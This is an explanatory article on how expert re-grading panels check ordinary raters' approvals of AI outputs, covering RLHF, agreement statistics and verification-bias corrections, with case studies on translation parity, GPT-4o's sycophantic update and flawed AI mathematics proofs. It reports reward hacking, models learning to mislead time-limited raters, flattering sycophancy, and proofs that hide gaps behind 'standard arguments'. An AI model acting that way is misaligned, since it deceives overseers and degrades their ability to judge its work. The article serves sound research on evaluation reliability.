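# Expert Re-grading Panels and the Reliability of Gold-Standard Labels

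## Gold labels, ordinary raters and why approved outputs are graded again

Expert re-grading checks how well people judge the work of AI systems. First, ordinary raters judge a set of outputs from an AI model (answers, summaries, computer programs), usually quickly. Researchers then give some of those outputs to expert re-graders, who are specialists from outside the rater pool, or to reviewers who can take as long as they like. The researchers treat this second verdict, called the reference label or gold label, as the truth. Comparing the two verdicts shows how often the ordinary raters approved work that did not deserve it.

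Developers use the first verdicts to evaluate a model and to train it, so an undeserved approval inflates the model's score and rewards the model for a flawed output.

### How human ratings train a model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a rater picks the best of two or more responses to the same prompt, and use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. Finally, the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model stands in for the raters because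 paying people to score so many responses would be too expensive.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, set out in detail. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 88%. Developers fit the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so no particular score means "correct". The raters' choices don't establish correctness either. As Lambert points out, the chosen response is better than the alternatives on the screen, but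 all of them may be wrong.

A model can learn to look right without being right, because raters judge what they can see in the time they have. A flaw that takes an hour to find won't affect the choice of a rater who has a few minutes, but a confident tone or a neat layout may well. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists human raters' ability to recognise good performance among the strong assumptions behind RLHF. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes human feedback as sometimes inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. The systematic flaws are the most troublesome here. Random slips tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but when most raters err in the same direction, the reward model learns their error as if it were a preference.

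Training then amplifies that mistake. Liu and colleagues define reward hacking as optimisation that leads a model to responses with a high predicted reward but no correspondingly high true value. A reward model that is accurate on average can still overrate certain responses, and the learning algorithm favours those responses. As the language model trains, it also begins to produce responses unlike any in the original comparisons, for which the reward model has little evidence. Developers usually penalise straying far from the starting model, which limits the problem without removing its cause.

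Some reward hacking is easy to spot. If a model repeats odd words because the reward model scores them highly, any reader will reject the result. Outputs that satisfy both the reward model and the rater are harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, what people with limited time think of it, and the score it earns in training. The training score imitates human opinion, which is an imperfect guide to correctness because people take shortcuts and approve flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long. The gap between opinion and correctness is presumably wider for longer and more complex outputs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that human judges are fast becoming the weak link in oversight for this reason, and that the errors they make under time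 pressure pass into the trained system.

### Where reference labels come from

To find out whether an approval was deserved, researchers need a verdict that they trust more than the rater's. Medicine has long had the same problem with diagnostic tests. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that researchers compare a test with a reference standard and assume the standard is 100% accurate, so every disagreement counts as a mistake by the test. They add that perfect standards are rare and that some patients will inevitably be misclassified. In a re-grading study, the ordinary raters take the place of the test and the gold labels serve as the reference standard, which can also be wrong.

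The easiest way to get a gold label is to ask the model questions whose answers researchers already know. This takes almost no judgement, but it checks only the final answer, and a model can reach the right answer through a bad argument. For computer programs, the usual source is a set of tests. Researchers run the program on inputs for which they know the proper output, and label it correct if it passes every test, even though it may contain bugs that no test triggers. Liu and colleagues note that automatic checks used as a training signal work only where someone can verify an output objectively, and that even there they capture a narrow notion of quality.

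Someone has to read a legal memo or a summary of a long report to judge it. Removing the time limit helps reviewers find flaws that anyone could spot by looking long enough, while using experts helps with flaws that a layperson would miss even with unlimited time. Researchers often want both. Wen and colleagues say that ground truth typically comes from experts working without a time limit, often several together, but that this is too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. Ordinary raters therefore judge nearly everything, and experts grade a small part of it again.

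The number of people needed to label an output depends on what they are judging. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide for researchers who study records of AI behaviour, accepts a single careful annotator for objective matters, such as whether a model's call to an outside tool succeeded. For harmfulness, quality or tone, it calls for several annotators because people often disagree and have biases. AI models now do much of the routine scoring, but Lambert writes that ground-truth labels still require human work.

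### Counting the raters' mistakes

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 600 correct and 400 flawed, and the reference labels are right about every one. Ordinary raters approve 540 of the correct outputs and 160 of the flawed ones.

| | Raters approve | Raters reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Flawed outputs | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

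The false positive rate is the share of flawed outputs that raters approve, here 160/400 or 40%. It measures how easily flawed work gets past the raters. The false approval share is the share of approved outputs that are flawed, here 160/700 or 22.9%. It is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to rely on an approved output. Medical researchers usually report its complement, the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a positive result is true. If approval counts as a positive result, that value is 540/700 or 77.1%.

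It is easy to quote one figure as if it were the other, and they behave differently. Let q be the share of all outputs that are flawed, F the false positive rate, and T the share of correct outputs that raters approve. Then

false approval share = qF / (qF + (1 − q)T)

In the example q is 0.4, F is 0.4 and T is 0.9, which gives 0.16/0.70. If the same raters grade a much weaker model, with 800 flawed outputs in 1,000, they approve 320 of the flawed outputs and 180 of the 200 correct ones. The false positive rate is still 40%, but the false approval share rises to 320/500, or 64%. Because this share depends on the proportion of flawed outputs, the share measured on a hand-built test set, say half correct and half flawed, doesn't show how far to trust approvals in ordinary use. Pavlou and colleagues make this point about medical studies in which the investigator sets the ratio of sick to healthy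 subjects.

The two figures can also move in opposite directions. A better model might produce only 200 flawed outputs and 800 correct ones, but with flaws that are harder to see. If raters approve 120 of the flawed outputs and 720 of the correct ones, the false positive rate rises to 60% while the false approval share falls to 14.3%. Users of this model are better off on average, but raters have a harder time finding its mistakes.

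The example also shows why approved outputs are graded again. Suppose that after a round of training the raters approve 740 outputs in 1,000, up from 700. The model may have improved and now get 680 right, in which case the raters, as accurate as before, approve 612 correct outputs and 128 flawed ones. Or the model may still get 600 right but produce more convincing flawed outputs, so that the raters approve 540 correct outputs and 200 flawed ones. Reference labels can distinguish these two cases, which the raters' verdicts can't do because both produce 740 approvals.

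### Measuring the experts

Experts also make mistakes, and two more rates measure how often. An expert's catch rate is the share of the flawed outputs they grade that they mark as flawed. Their false alarm rate is the share of the correct outputs they grade that they mark as flawed. An expert who graded all 1,000 outputs and marked 320 of the 400 flawed ones and 30 of the 600 correct ones as flawed would have a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. A false alarm, in which an expert rejects a correct output, is the opposite of a false positive as defined above, in which a rater approves a flawed one.

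Calculating either figure requires a source of truth other than the expert, which is a problem when the expert's job is to supply the truth. One way around this is for researchers to plant errors in the outputs that experts check. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that judges teaching videos, uses both terms in this way, for experts who check AI outputs, some with planted errors.

Where no such check exists, researchers usually look at whether the experts agree with each other instead. Suppose two experts grade the same 100 outputs. They agree on passing 70 and failing 14. Of the other 16, the first expert passes eight and the second passes the remaining eight.

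| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A passes | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Expert A fails | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

They agree on 84 outputs in 100. That sounds high, but two people who each pass most of what they see will agree often even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, interpret the fraction as the graders' agreement beyond chance, divided by the agreement beyond chance they would have reached if they had agreed perfectly. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

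Chance agreement is calculated from each expert's pass rate. Both experts pass 78% of outputs and fail 22%. If they gave verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both pass an output 0.78 × 0.78 = 60.8% of the time and both fail it 0.22 × 0.22 = 4.8% of the time, for a total of 65.7% when the unrounded figures are added. They actually agree on 84% of outputs, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.657)/(1 − 0.657), or about 0.53. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest that kappa is often easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The experts disagree on 16% of outputs, slightly less than half the 34.3% expected by chance.

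Other versions of kappa define chance differently, so a reported value depends on the version used. If chance means tossing a fair coin, p_e is 50% and the same grades give 0.68. Vanbelle and colleagues also describe measures of agreement on each verdict separately, which are informative when a study is looking for flaws. The two experts each pass 78 outputs and agree on 70 of them, or 90%. They each fail 22 and agree on 14 of them, or 64%. Cohen's formula covers exactly two graders; for larger panels, researchers often use an extension called Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs of graders. These measures don't test whether the verdicts are correct, so two experts who miss the same flaw count as agreeing.

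### The steps of a re-grading study

Researchers begin a re-grading study by selecting the outputs that the experts will see. In the example, they could send all 1,000, only the 700 that raters approved, or a random sample of either. They then decide what to tell the experts about the task, where the outputs came from and the first verdicts. The guide to log analysis recommends that people who label data to check an automatic scanner should not know what the scanner found or what result the researcher expects. The same worry applies to a panel that checks human raters.

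Next, the experts review the outputs. The researchers decide how much time the experts have and what instructions they get about what counts as a flaw. If more than one expert grades each output, the researchers combine the grades into a single reference label using an adjudication rule, such as a majority vote.

Last, they infer something about the raters or the model from the labels, and the first step limits what they can conclude. If experts grade only the 700 approved outputs and find 160 flawed ones, that is enough to calculate the false approval share, but the false positive rate also requires the total number of flawed outputs, and 240 of those are among the 300 that the raters rejected.

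## What expert graders catch and what gets past them

A second verdict is useful only if the people giving it are not prone to the same mistakes as the ordinary raters. The usual safeguard is a held-out panel, whose members have the skill the task needs and neither supplied the feedback that trained the model nor chose the outputs they grade. The term comes from machine learning, where developers hold some examples out of a model's training and later use them to test it.

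Suppose a developer trains a medical model on the ratings of twenty doctors and then asks the same doctors to grade its answers. Training has pushed the model towards answers that these doctors approve, including those they approve by mistake, so their new grades will probably be too favourable. If the doctors also choose which answers to grade, they may choose the most impressive ones, or the ones about diseases they know best. Doctors who have never treated the disease may do little better than the raters they are supposed to check.

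A panel's skill is easy to overestimate. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, point out that the "experts" in earlier research on rating translations were computational linguists who built translation systems. They may not have been expert translators.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a panel closer to the ideal. They tested AI systems on ten research-level mathematics problems and asked each problem's author to suggest referees in its field. Editors assigned the solutions to referees and replaced the AI systems' names with animal names. Most of the reviewers in the cases below were less independent, which limits how much their verdicts can prove.

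### Translators re-grade a claim of human parity

In 2018, experts overturned a well-known favourable verdict on machine translation. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) had reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's system translated Chinese news as well as people did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored translations from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time and in random order. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the human and machine translations.

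Parity in this sense is easier to reach when raters are inattentive or unskilled. People who can't tell a good translation from a mediocre one will give both similar scores, and the study will find no significant difference between them.

Läubli and colleagues had professional translators, who averaged 13.7 years of experience, grade the same human and machine translations again. Four judged adequacy, meaning how well each translation expressed the Chinese original, and four judged fluency, seeing only the English. Each picked the better of two translations or declared a tie, sometimes for a single sentence and sometimes for a whole article, which averaged about eight sentences. To catch anyone choosing at random, the researchers planted items in which they had scrambled most of one translation's words, and they replaced a translator who did badly on these. They also discarded the single-sentence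 choices of four translators who had seen some of the same text in whole articles.

| Question | Text shown | Choices for the human translation, ties excluded | Share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 86 of 189 | 46% | 0.244 |
| Adequacy | Whole articles | 104 of 178 | 58% | below 0.05 |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 106 of 172 | 62% | below 0.01 |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 99 of 143 | 69% | below 0.001 |

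The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the translators had no real preference. On adequacy, professionals who saw one sentence at a time showed no significant preference, just like the crowd workers. A difference emerged only when the professionals could read the whole article.

One six-sentence article about a new app shows why. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Microsoft's system was prone to errors of this kind because it translated each sentence separately. The crowd workers could not have noticed them because they graded single sentences.

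*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) tested whether expertise matters once raters have some context. The raters were two professional translators and three bilingual language technology researchers with no translation qualifications. All five saw each article's sentences in order, with the source sentences before and after, and ranked the human translation against Microsoft's and Google's. A statistical method converted each group's rankings into one score per translation. The professionals' rankings gave the human translation 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. The non-experts' rankings gave 1.32 and 0.94, which was not a significant difference.

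The comparison involved only five people, so something other than expertise could explain the gap. One of the two professionals was a native English speaker, whereas all three non-experts were native Chinese speakers. Läubli and colleagues suspect that native speakers of the source language may be more lenient toward machine translation because it tends to be more literal. But Toral and colleagues cite an earlier project covering 11 languages in which crowd workers consistently gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did and corrected very little. Expertise probably makes graders stricter, but a sample of five is too small to show by how much.

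The choice of test sentences had also favoured the machine. Half came from English news that people had translated into Chinese for the test, so the system was translating them back into English. Toral and colleagues expected these sentences to be easier because translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. On articles first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's scored 1.20. On those first written in English, Microsoft's scored 1.06 and the human translation scored 0.77, although this difference was not significant.

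Neither re-grading had an independent source of truth. Läubli and colleagues assumed that the professional human translations were better and treated a stronger preference for them as a sign of better judging. That assumption was reasonable in 2018 but uncertain, since Toral and colleagues found important problems in the human translations too. The experts agreed only weakly with each other. Cohen's kappa was 0.254 for the two professionals in Toral's study, against 0.130 for the non-experts, and it ranged from 0.13 to 0.32 in Läubli's. The experts' combined choices could show which set of translations was better, but one expert's choice would have been a poor gold label for a single sentence.

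### Raters who reward the right manner

Crowd workers made a similar mistake about chatbots a few years later. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) studied imitation models, which are weaker models trained on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case ChatGPT. Before this training, the models often failed to follow instructions. Afterward, they stayed on task, and crowd workers often rated their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. So did GPT-4, which the researchers used as an automatic judge.

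On benchmarks, however, adding more imitation data improved scores little and sometimes lowered them, while starting from a larger model steadily raised them. The researchers concluded that more examples of ChatGPT's answers could not give imitation models the ability they lacked. The crowd workers had noticed a real improvement in following instructions and apparently assumed that everything else had improved too.

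The evidence against the crowd workers' ratings here came from benchmarks, so we learn more about ordinary raters than about experts. It is also indirect, because benchmarks use their own questions, and a low score doesn't prove that any particular answer the crowd workers liked was wrong. Someone would have had to regrade those same answers to show that.

OpenAI had experts try an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, but favourable data from users outweighed their doubts. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

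The developers had added a reward signal to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

OpenAI's expert testers were less sure. They were experienced model designers who spent a lot of time using each new model before release. Some said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Managers weighed this vague unease against clear positive results and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such concerns in future, even when the metrics are good.

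The testers were not a fully held-out panel, because they worked for the developer and judged outputs from their own conversations with the model. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers there were or how many objected, so readers can't calculate a catch rate from its account. The testers noticed a symptom of the flaw but didn't identify the flaw itself, and there was no written test for sycophancy that could have turned their impression into a failing grade.

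### Flawed work that passed a review

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians launched a challenge called First Proof. They published ten research problems whose solutions they had kept private, and gave the public about a week to try AI systems on them. OpenAI released its model's attempts on February 14. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave six of the ten a high chance of being correct, Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

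Six days later, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had initially believed its solution to problem 2 was likely correct, but had changed its mind because of the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought that at least five of its solutions had a high chance of being correct, and several others remained under review.

If problem 2 was one of Pachocki's six, at least one of the six approvals (about 17%) was wrong, though six solutions are far too few to predict anything. The flawed proof got past OpenAI's review, but it is unclear whose mistake this was. OpenAI had consulted experts during the week but doesn't say who first judged problem 2 likely correct, or whether a specialist in the problem's field had read the proof.

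The experts OpenAI consulted helped shape some of the proofs, so they were not held out. For some problems, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after an expert had commented on it. For others, people chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI itself said the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

Even good experts would have struggled with some of the solutions. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers found some nearly impossible to check for correctness, which was one reason they arranged formal refereeing for the next round.

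Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, ran an automated proof checker on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. The checker found nontrivial mistakes in every preprint, and human experts confirmed them.

The sources don't show that expert reviewers approved the 11 flawed papers, and neither identifies a human reviewer who did. Nie and colleagues write that OpenAI's internal models overlooked the mistakes. Shurui Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) attributes the oversight to OpenAI's "internal review" in one passage and to its "internal model" in a table. Liu also worked on the study by Nie and colleagues, so "internal review" is probably a looser description of the same event, not separate evidence that staff had checked the papers.

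According to both sources, the papers' main conclusions survived revision despite the mistakes. A grader who fails any proof with a nontrivial mistake would fail all 11, while one who checks only whether the main result holds would pass them all. The 11 papers are therefore good evidence that AI reviewers missed errors that experts could confirm once someone had pointed them out, but little evidence of how many errors experts would have missed on their own.

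The same caution applies to the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published on October 6, 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. But Liu notes that about half of the 722 were unverified at release, and there is no sign that an expert had approved the three.

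There are clearer examples of people missing errors. Nie and colleagues' checker found a mistake in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. They say that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had all missed it, but they don't identify the human reviewers, and Liu, who worked on the proof, mentions only the AI rounds. The checker also found mistakes in papers that leading mathematics journals had already published, presumably after expert refereeing, and the authors revised them.

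Journals in other fields publish serious errors too. For *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. Major errors can therefore survive expert review even when no AI model wrote the text, but we can't estimate from this collection how often reviewers miss them, because the researchers selected papers known to contain errors.

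### Why experts miss errors

Experts, like ordinary raters, rely on shortcuts. They may take good writing as a sign of competence, which is sensible when most people who write fluently about a subject also understand it. AI models weaken that connection. Läubli and colleagues note that machine translation errors became harder to spot as the translations became more fluent. In mathematics, the February round of First Proof produced many solutions that Howlett described as "very convincing nonsense", though on close reading experts began questioning several of them almost as soon as they appeared.

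Even a specialist's first reaction may need correcting. In August 2026 an OpenAI model proved that a certain kind of group, a mathematical object, exists. The group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that the discovery was stunning until he read the paper as he would a human's. He and some colleagues then found it less original than it first seemed. He was reconsidering the result's novelty, not its correctness, but a referee who stopped at the first impression would still have misjudged that novelty.

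A proof can also draw the reader's attention away from a gap. In the second round of First Proof, the referees repeatedly found that AI solutions covered the routine parts in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest step. In some solutions, the only support given for a crucial claim was that it followed from "standard arguments". Correct details elsewhere can make a reader more willing to trust the missing step, even though they don't make it more likely to be true.

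Suppose a proof has 40 steps, one of which is wrong, and a referee has time to check ten. If the referee picks ten at random, they have a 25% chance of including the wrong one. The chance is lower if the error is in a one-line appeal to a known method and the referee favors steps that are written out. An expert who knows where such proofs usually fail can do much better by going straight to the difficult step. But checking that step may require reconstructing an argument missing from the proof, which is closer to doing research than to reading.

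The referees also found solutions that cited papers for results those papers did not contain, even though some of the AI systems had tools for checking references. The cited paper may be real and on the right subject, so the reader has to open it and look for the theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues also report that several solutions to one problem copied the wording, terminology and even the labels of an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. A reader who didn't know that paper might have credited the AI system with someone else's ideas.

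These are all faults the referees caught, so their reports show what makes a flawed proof hard to grade, but not how many flawed proofs they missed.

Expertise is also narrower than job titles suggest. The ten problems in the second round came from fields as far apart as computability theory, the geometry of metric spaces and the study of random differential equations. A mathematician from one of these fields can follow the general logic of a proof in another but may not know which "standard arguments" really are standard, or which well-known theorem fails in the case at hand. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the team was particularly pleased with its model's answers to problems 4 and 6 in the February round because many team members knew those fields. This implies that fewer of them could judge the other answers, including the one to problem 2.

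### Missed errors and models that learn to fool experts

RLHF on experts' approval may favour the flaws they overlook, as it can with ordinary raters. But an expert's mistake doesn't show that a model learned to cause it. No such training was involved when reviewers missed the 91 errors in published papers, and a referee may miss a flaw in an AI proof simply because the proof is long and difficult.

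To test for this, researchers would need versions of a model from before and after training on expert approval, a held-out panel to grade both, and a source of truth more reliable than the panel, such as computer-checked proofs. Suppose the earlier version produces 400 flawed outputs in 1,000 and the experts catch 320 of them (80%). After training, the model produces 300 flawed outputs and the experts catch 180 (60%). The experts now approve 120 flawed outputs, up from 80, even though the model produces fewer of them.

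Even this result would be ambiguous, because a better model's remaining flaws may be harder to find regardless of what its training rewarded. The researchers would also need a comparison model that had improved as much without training on expert approval. If experts caught 80% of the comparison model's flaws but only 60% of the flaws in the model trained on expert approval, that training would be the likely cause of the difference.

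None of the cases above includes such a comparison. Wen and colleagues studied how training affects the judgement of people with limited time, not whether it can mislead specialists who have as long as they need. The translation studies compared ways of grading, and no one had trained the translation system on the professionals' approval. The withdrawn First Proof solution and the Manin draft show at most that reviewers missed an error.

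The cases include many errors that experts probably missed, mostly in published papers, but the GPT-4o update is the only case in which training may have helped a flaw get past them. A reward based on user approval probably helped make the model sycophantic, and the expert testers failed to name the problem. However, the approval came from ordinary users, the update included several other changes, and nobody measured how often the testers caught flaws before and after it. Some testers also noticed that something was wrong, which would be unlikely if the model had learned to fool them.

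Selection can put similar pressure on a panel without any training. When people choose the best of several attempts, as OpenAI did for some First Proof problems, they may choose the most convincing one. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and each of its flawed attempts has a 20% chance of convincing a reviewer. With four independent attempts, the chance that at least one convinces the reviewer rises to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

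## Which outputs the experts see

Researchers can rarely afford to have experts grade every output, so they choose some. Approved outputs are the obvious choice because users rely on them and training rewards them.

In the example with 1,000 outputs, however, grading only the 700 approved ones gives the false approval share (22.9%) but not the false positive rate, because the 300 rejected outputs include 240 flawed ones. If the researchers calculate the false positive rate from the graded outputs anyway, they get 160/160, or 100%, because the raters approved every flawed output in that set.

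Statisticians call this partial verification bias. Arifin and Yusof (2022) explain in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* that it arises when the result of the test under study influences which patients get the definitive test. In their data, 2,688 patients had a heart scan, but only 471 went on to have angiography, the invasive procedure that settles whether an artery is blocked. Of those 471, 427 had a positive scan. Among the 471, the scan was wrongly positive in 86% of healthy patients. This probably far overstates the rate among all healthy patients, because it leaves out those who had a negative scan and no angiography.

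The researchers have no grades for the 300 rejected outputs, so they can only give a range for the false positive rate. It runs from 35% (160/460), if all 300 are flawed, to 100%, if none are.

### When approved outputs are enough

Grading only the approved outputs is enough to learn how far to trust them and whether a rise in approvals reflects better work. In the earlier example with 740 approvals, the number of flawed outputs the experts found among them (128 or 200) would show whether the work had improved.

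If two groups of raters judge the same outputs, experts can determine which group is easier to fool by grading only the outputs that at least one group approved. If one group approves 160 flawed outputs and the other approves 120, the second group's false positive rate is three-quarters of the first's. The total number of flawed outputs is unknown, but it is the same for both groups, so it cancels out of the ratio.

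The bias doesn't cancel out when researchers compare two models. Suppose a second model produces 400 correct and 600 flawed outputs, and the raters are as skilled as before. They approve 360 of the correct outputs and 240 of the flawed ones. A third model produces 700 correct and 300 flawed outputs, but its flaws are harder to spot. The raters approve 630 of the correct outputs and 187 of the flawed ones.

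| | Flawed outputs | Approved and correct | Approved and flawed | False approval share | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 400 | 540 | 160 | 22.9% | 40% |
| Second model | 600 | 360 | 240 | 40% | 40% |
| Third model | 300 | 630 | 187 | 22.9% | 62% |

The second model makes more mistakes than the first, and the raters catch the same proportion of each model's mistakes. Researchers who graded only approved outputs might wrongly conclude that the second model is better at misleading people. The third model's flawed outputs get past the raters far more often than the first model's, but these researchers would see no difference between the two. A study of whether training makes flawed outputs more convincing therefore needs some information about the rejected outputs.

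### Sampling the rejected outputs

A small random sample of rejected outputs can supply the missing data. Suppose the experts grade all 700 approved outputs and find 160 flawed, then grade 30 of the 300 rejected outputs and find 24 flawed. Dividing 160 by the 184 flawed outputs they found gives a false positive rate of 87%. This is much too high because the experts graded every approved output but only a tenth of the rejected ones.

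The standard remedy is a correction that Begg and Greenes proposed for medical tests. It uses the graded items to estimate what the ungraded ones contain. In the sample, 24/30 or 80% of the rejected outputs are flawed, so about 80% of all 300 should be, which makes 240. The false positive rate is then 160/(160 + 240), or 40%, which is the true value. In symbols, if a is the number of flawed outputs among the approved ones, R is the number of rejected outputs, and experts find c flawed outputs in a random sample of m rejected ones,

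false positive rate = a / (a + R × c/m)

Correcting for verification bias can reverse a study's conclusion. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a cancer scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers. They biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find five. Among those biopsied, the scan detects 91% of cancers and is normal for 58% of people without cancer. After correction, these figures become 57% and 91%.

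Chance affects the estimate, because another random sample of 30 rejected outputs would probably contain a different number of flawed ones.

| Flawed outputs among the 30 | Estimated flawed outputs among the 300 | Estimated false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 44% |
| 22 | 220 | 42% |
| 24 | 240 | 40% |
| 26 | 260 | 38% |
| 28 | 280 | 36% |

If 240 of the 300 are flawed, more than 95% of samples of 30 will contain between 20 and 28 flawed outputs. Thirty extra grades thus narrow the possible range from 35–100% to roughly 36–44%. Mixing in rejected outputs also makes it harder for the experts to guess that everything they see was approved.

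### Weighting each grade

The Begg–Greenes correction in effect counts each flawed output in the rejected sample ten times, because each had a one-in-ten chance of reaching the experts. Inverse probability weighting extends this to any sampling plan by counting an output's grade 1/π times, where π is the output's chance of reaching the experts. The estimated false positive rate is the weighted count of approved flawed outputs divided by the weighted count of all flawed outputs.

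This lets researchers concentrate on the outputs that interest them most. Suppose several raters judged each output and rejected 300, 200 of them unanimously and 100 in close calls. The researchers send the experts 50 of the close calls and ten of the unanimous rejections. The experts find 30 flawed outputs among the close calls, each with a weight of 2, and nine among the unanimous rejections, each with a weight of 20. The estimated number of flawed outputs is therefore 60 + 180 = 240. Without the weights, the researchers would see 39 flawed outputs in 60, infer 195 in 300, and put the false positive rate at 45%.

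Researchers who draw the sample themselves know the weights. If someone else chose the items, as when doctors decide which patients need a biopsy, the researchers have to estimate each item's chance of selection from what they know about it, usually with a statistical model. Arifin and Yusof explain that the methods then assume that labels are "missing at random". Whether an item gets a reference label may depend on recorded information, such as the first verdict, but among items with the same recorded information, it must not depend on the true label.

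It's easy to break this assumption without noticing, because the grades themselves wouldn't reveal the mistake. For example, the 30 rejected outputs might have reached the experts because the model's developers contested the rejections. Developers are more likely to contest a rejection when the output is correct, so the experts might find only 12 of the 30 flawed. The correction would then estimate 120 flawed outputs among the 300 and a false positive rate of 57%.

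One response is to try different assumptions about the selection. Arifin and Yusof describe a method by Zhou that requires the researcher to specify how much more likely a diseased patient is to be verified than a healthy one with the same test result. This ratio is usually unknown, so researchers enter a range of values and get a range of answers. If correct outputs were six times as likely as flawed ones to be contested, the 12 flawed and 18 correct outputs would represent 240 flawed and 60 correct outputs, and the false positive rate would return to 40%. A researcher who thought any ratio from one to six was plausible would have to report a false positive rate between 40% and 57%.

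The correction also needs at least some grades from every group of outputs. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analysed a prostate cancer study that had almost none for its largest group. The study gave 403 men three screening tests and advised a biopsy if any was positive. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted something on his scan. Anything the correction implied about the other 220 men depended on his result. Day and colleagues repeat the usual advice to verify a random share of the people who test negative.

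Their study also shows how the work grows when several tests decide who gets verified. Three tests with two possible results each can give eight combinations, and the correction treats each combination separately. Likewise, if three groups of raters judged the same outputs, experts would need to grade some outputs from each of the eight combinations of verdicts, including those that all three groups rejected.

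### When flawed outputs are rare

The correction is fairly stable in the running example because most of the rejected outputs are flawed. It becomes erratic when experts sample from a large group of outputs that contains few flawed ones, which is likely when raters approve nearly everything a good model produces.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and raters reject 300. Experts grade all 300, find 200 flawed, and then grade a random 97 of the 9,700 approved outputs. Each flawed output in that sample represents 100 flawed outputs among those approved. If the experts find one, the estimated false positive rate is 100/(100 + 200), or 33%. If they find two, it is 50%, and if they find three, it is 60%. If the approved outputs actually contain 200 flawed ones, the true rate is 50%, but about 13% of samples will contain no flawed outputs, and researchers who draw one of those samples will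 estimate a rate of 0%.

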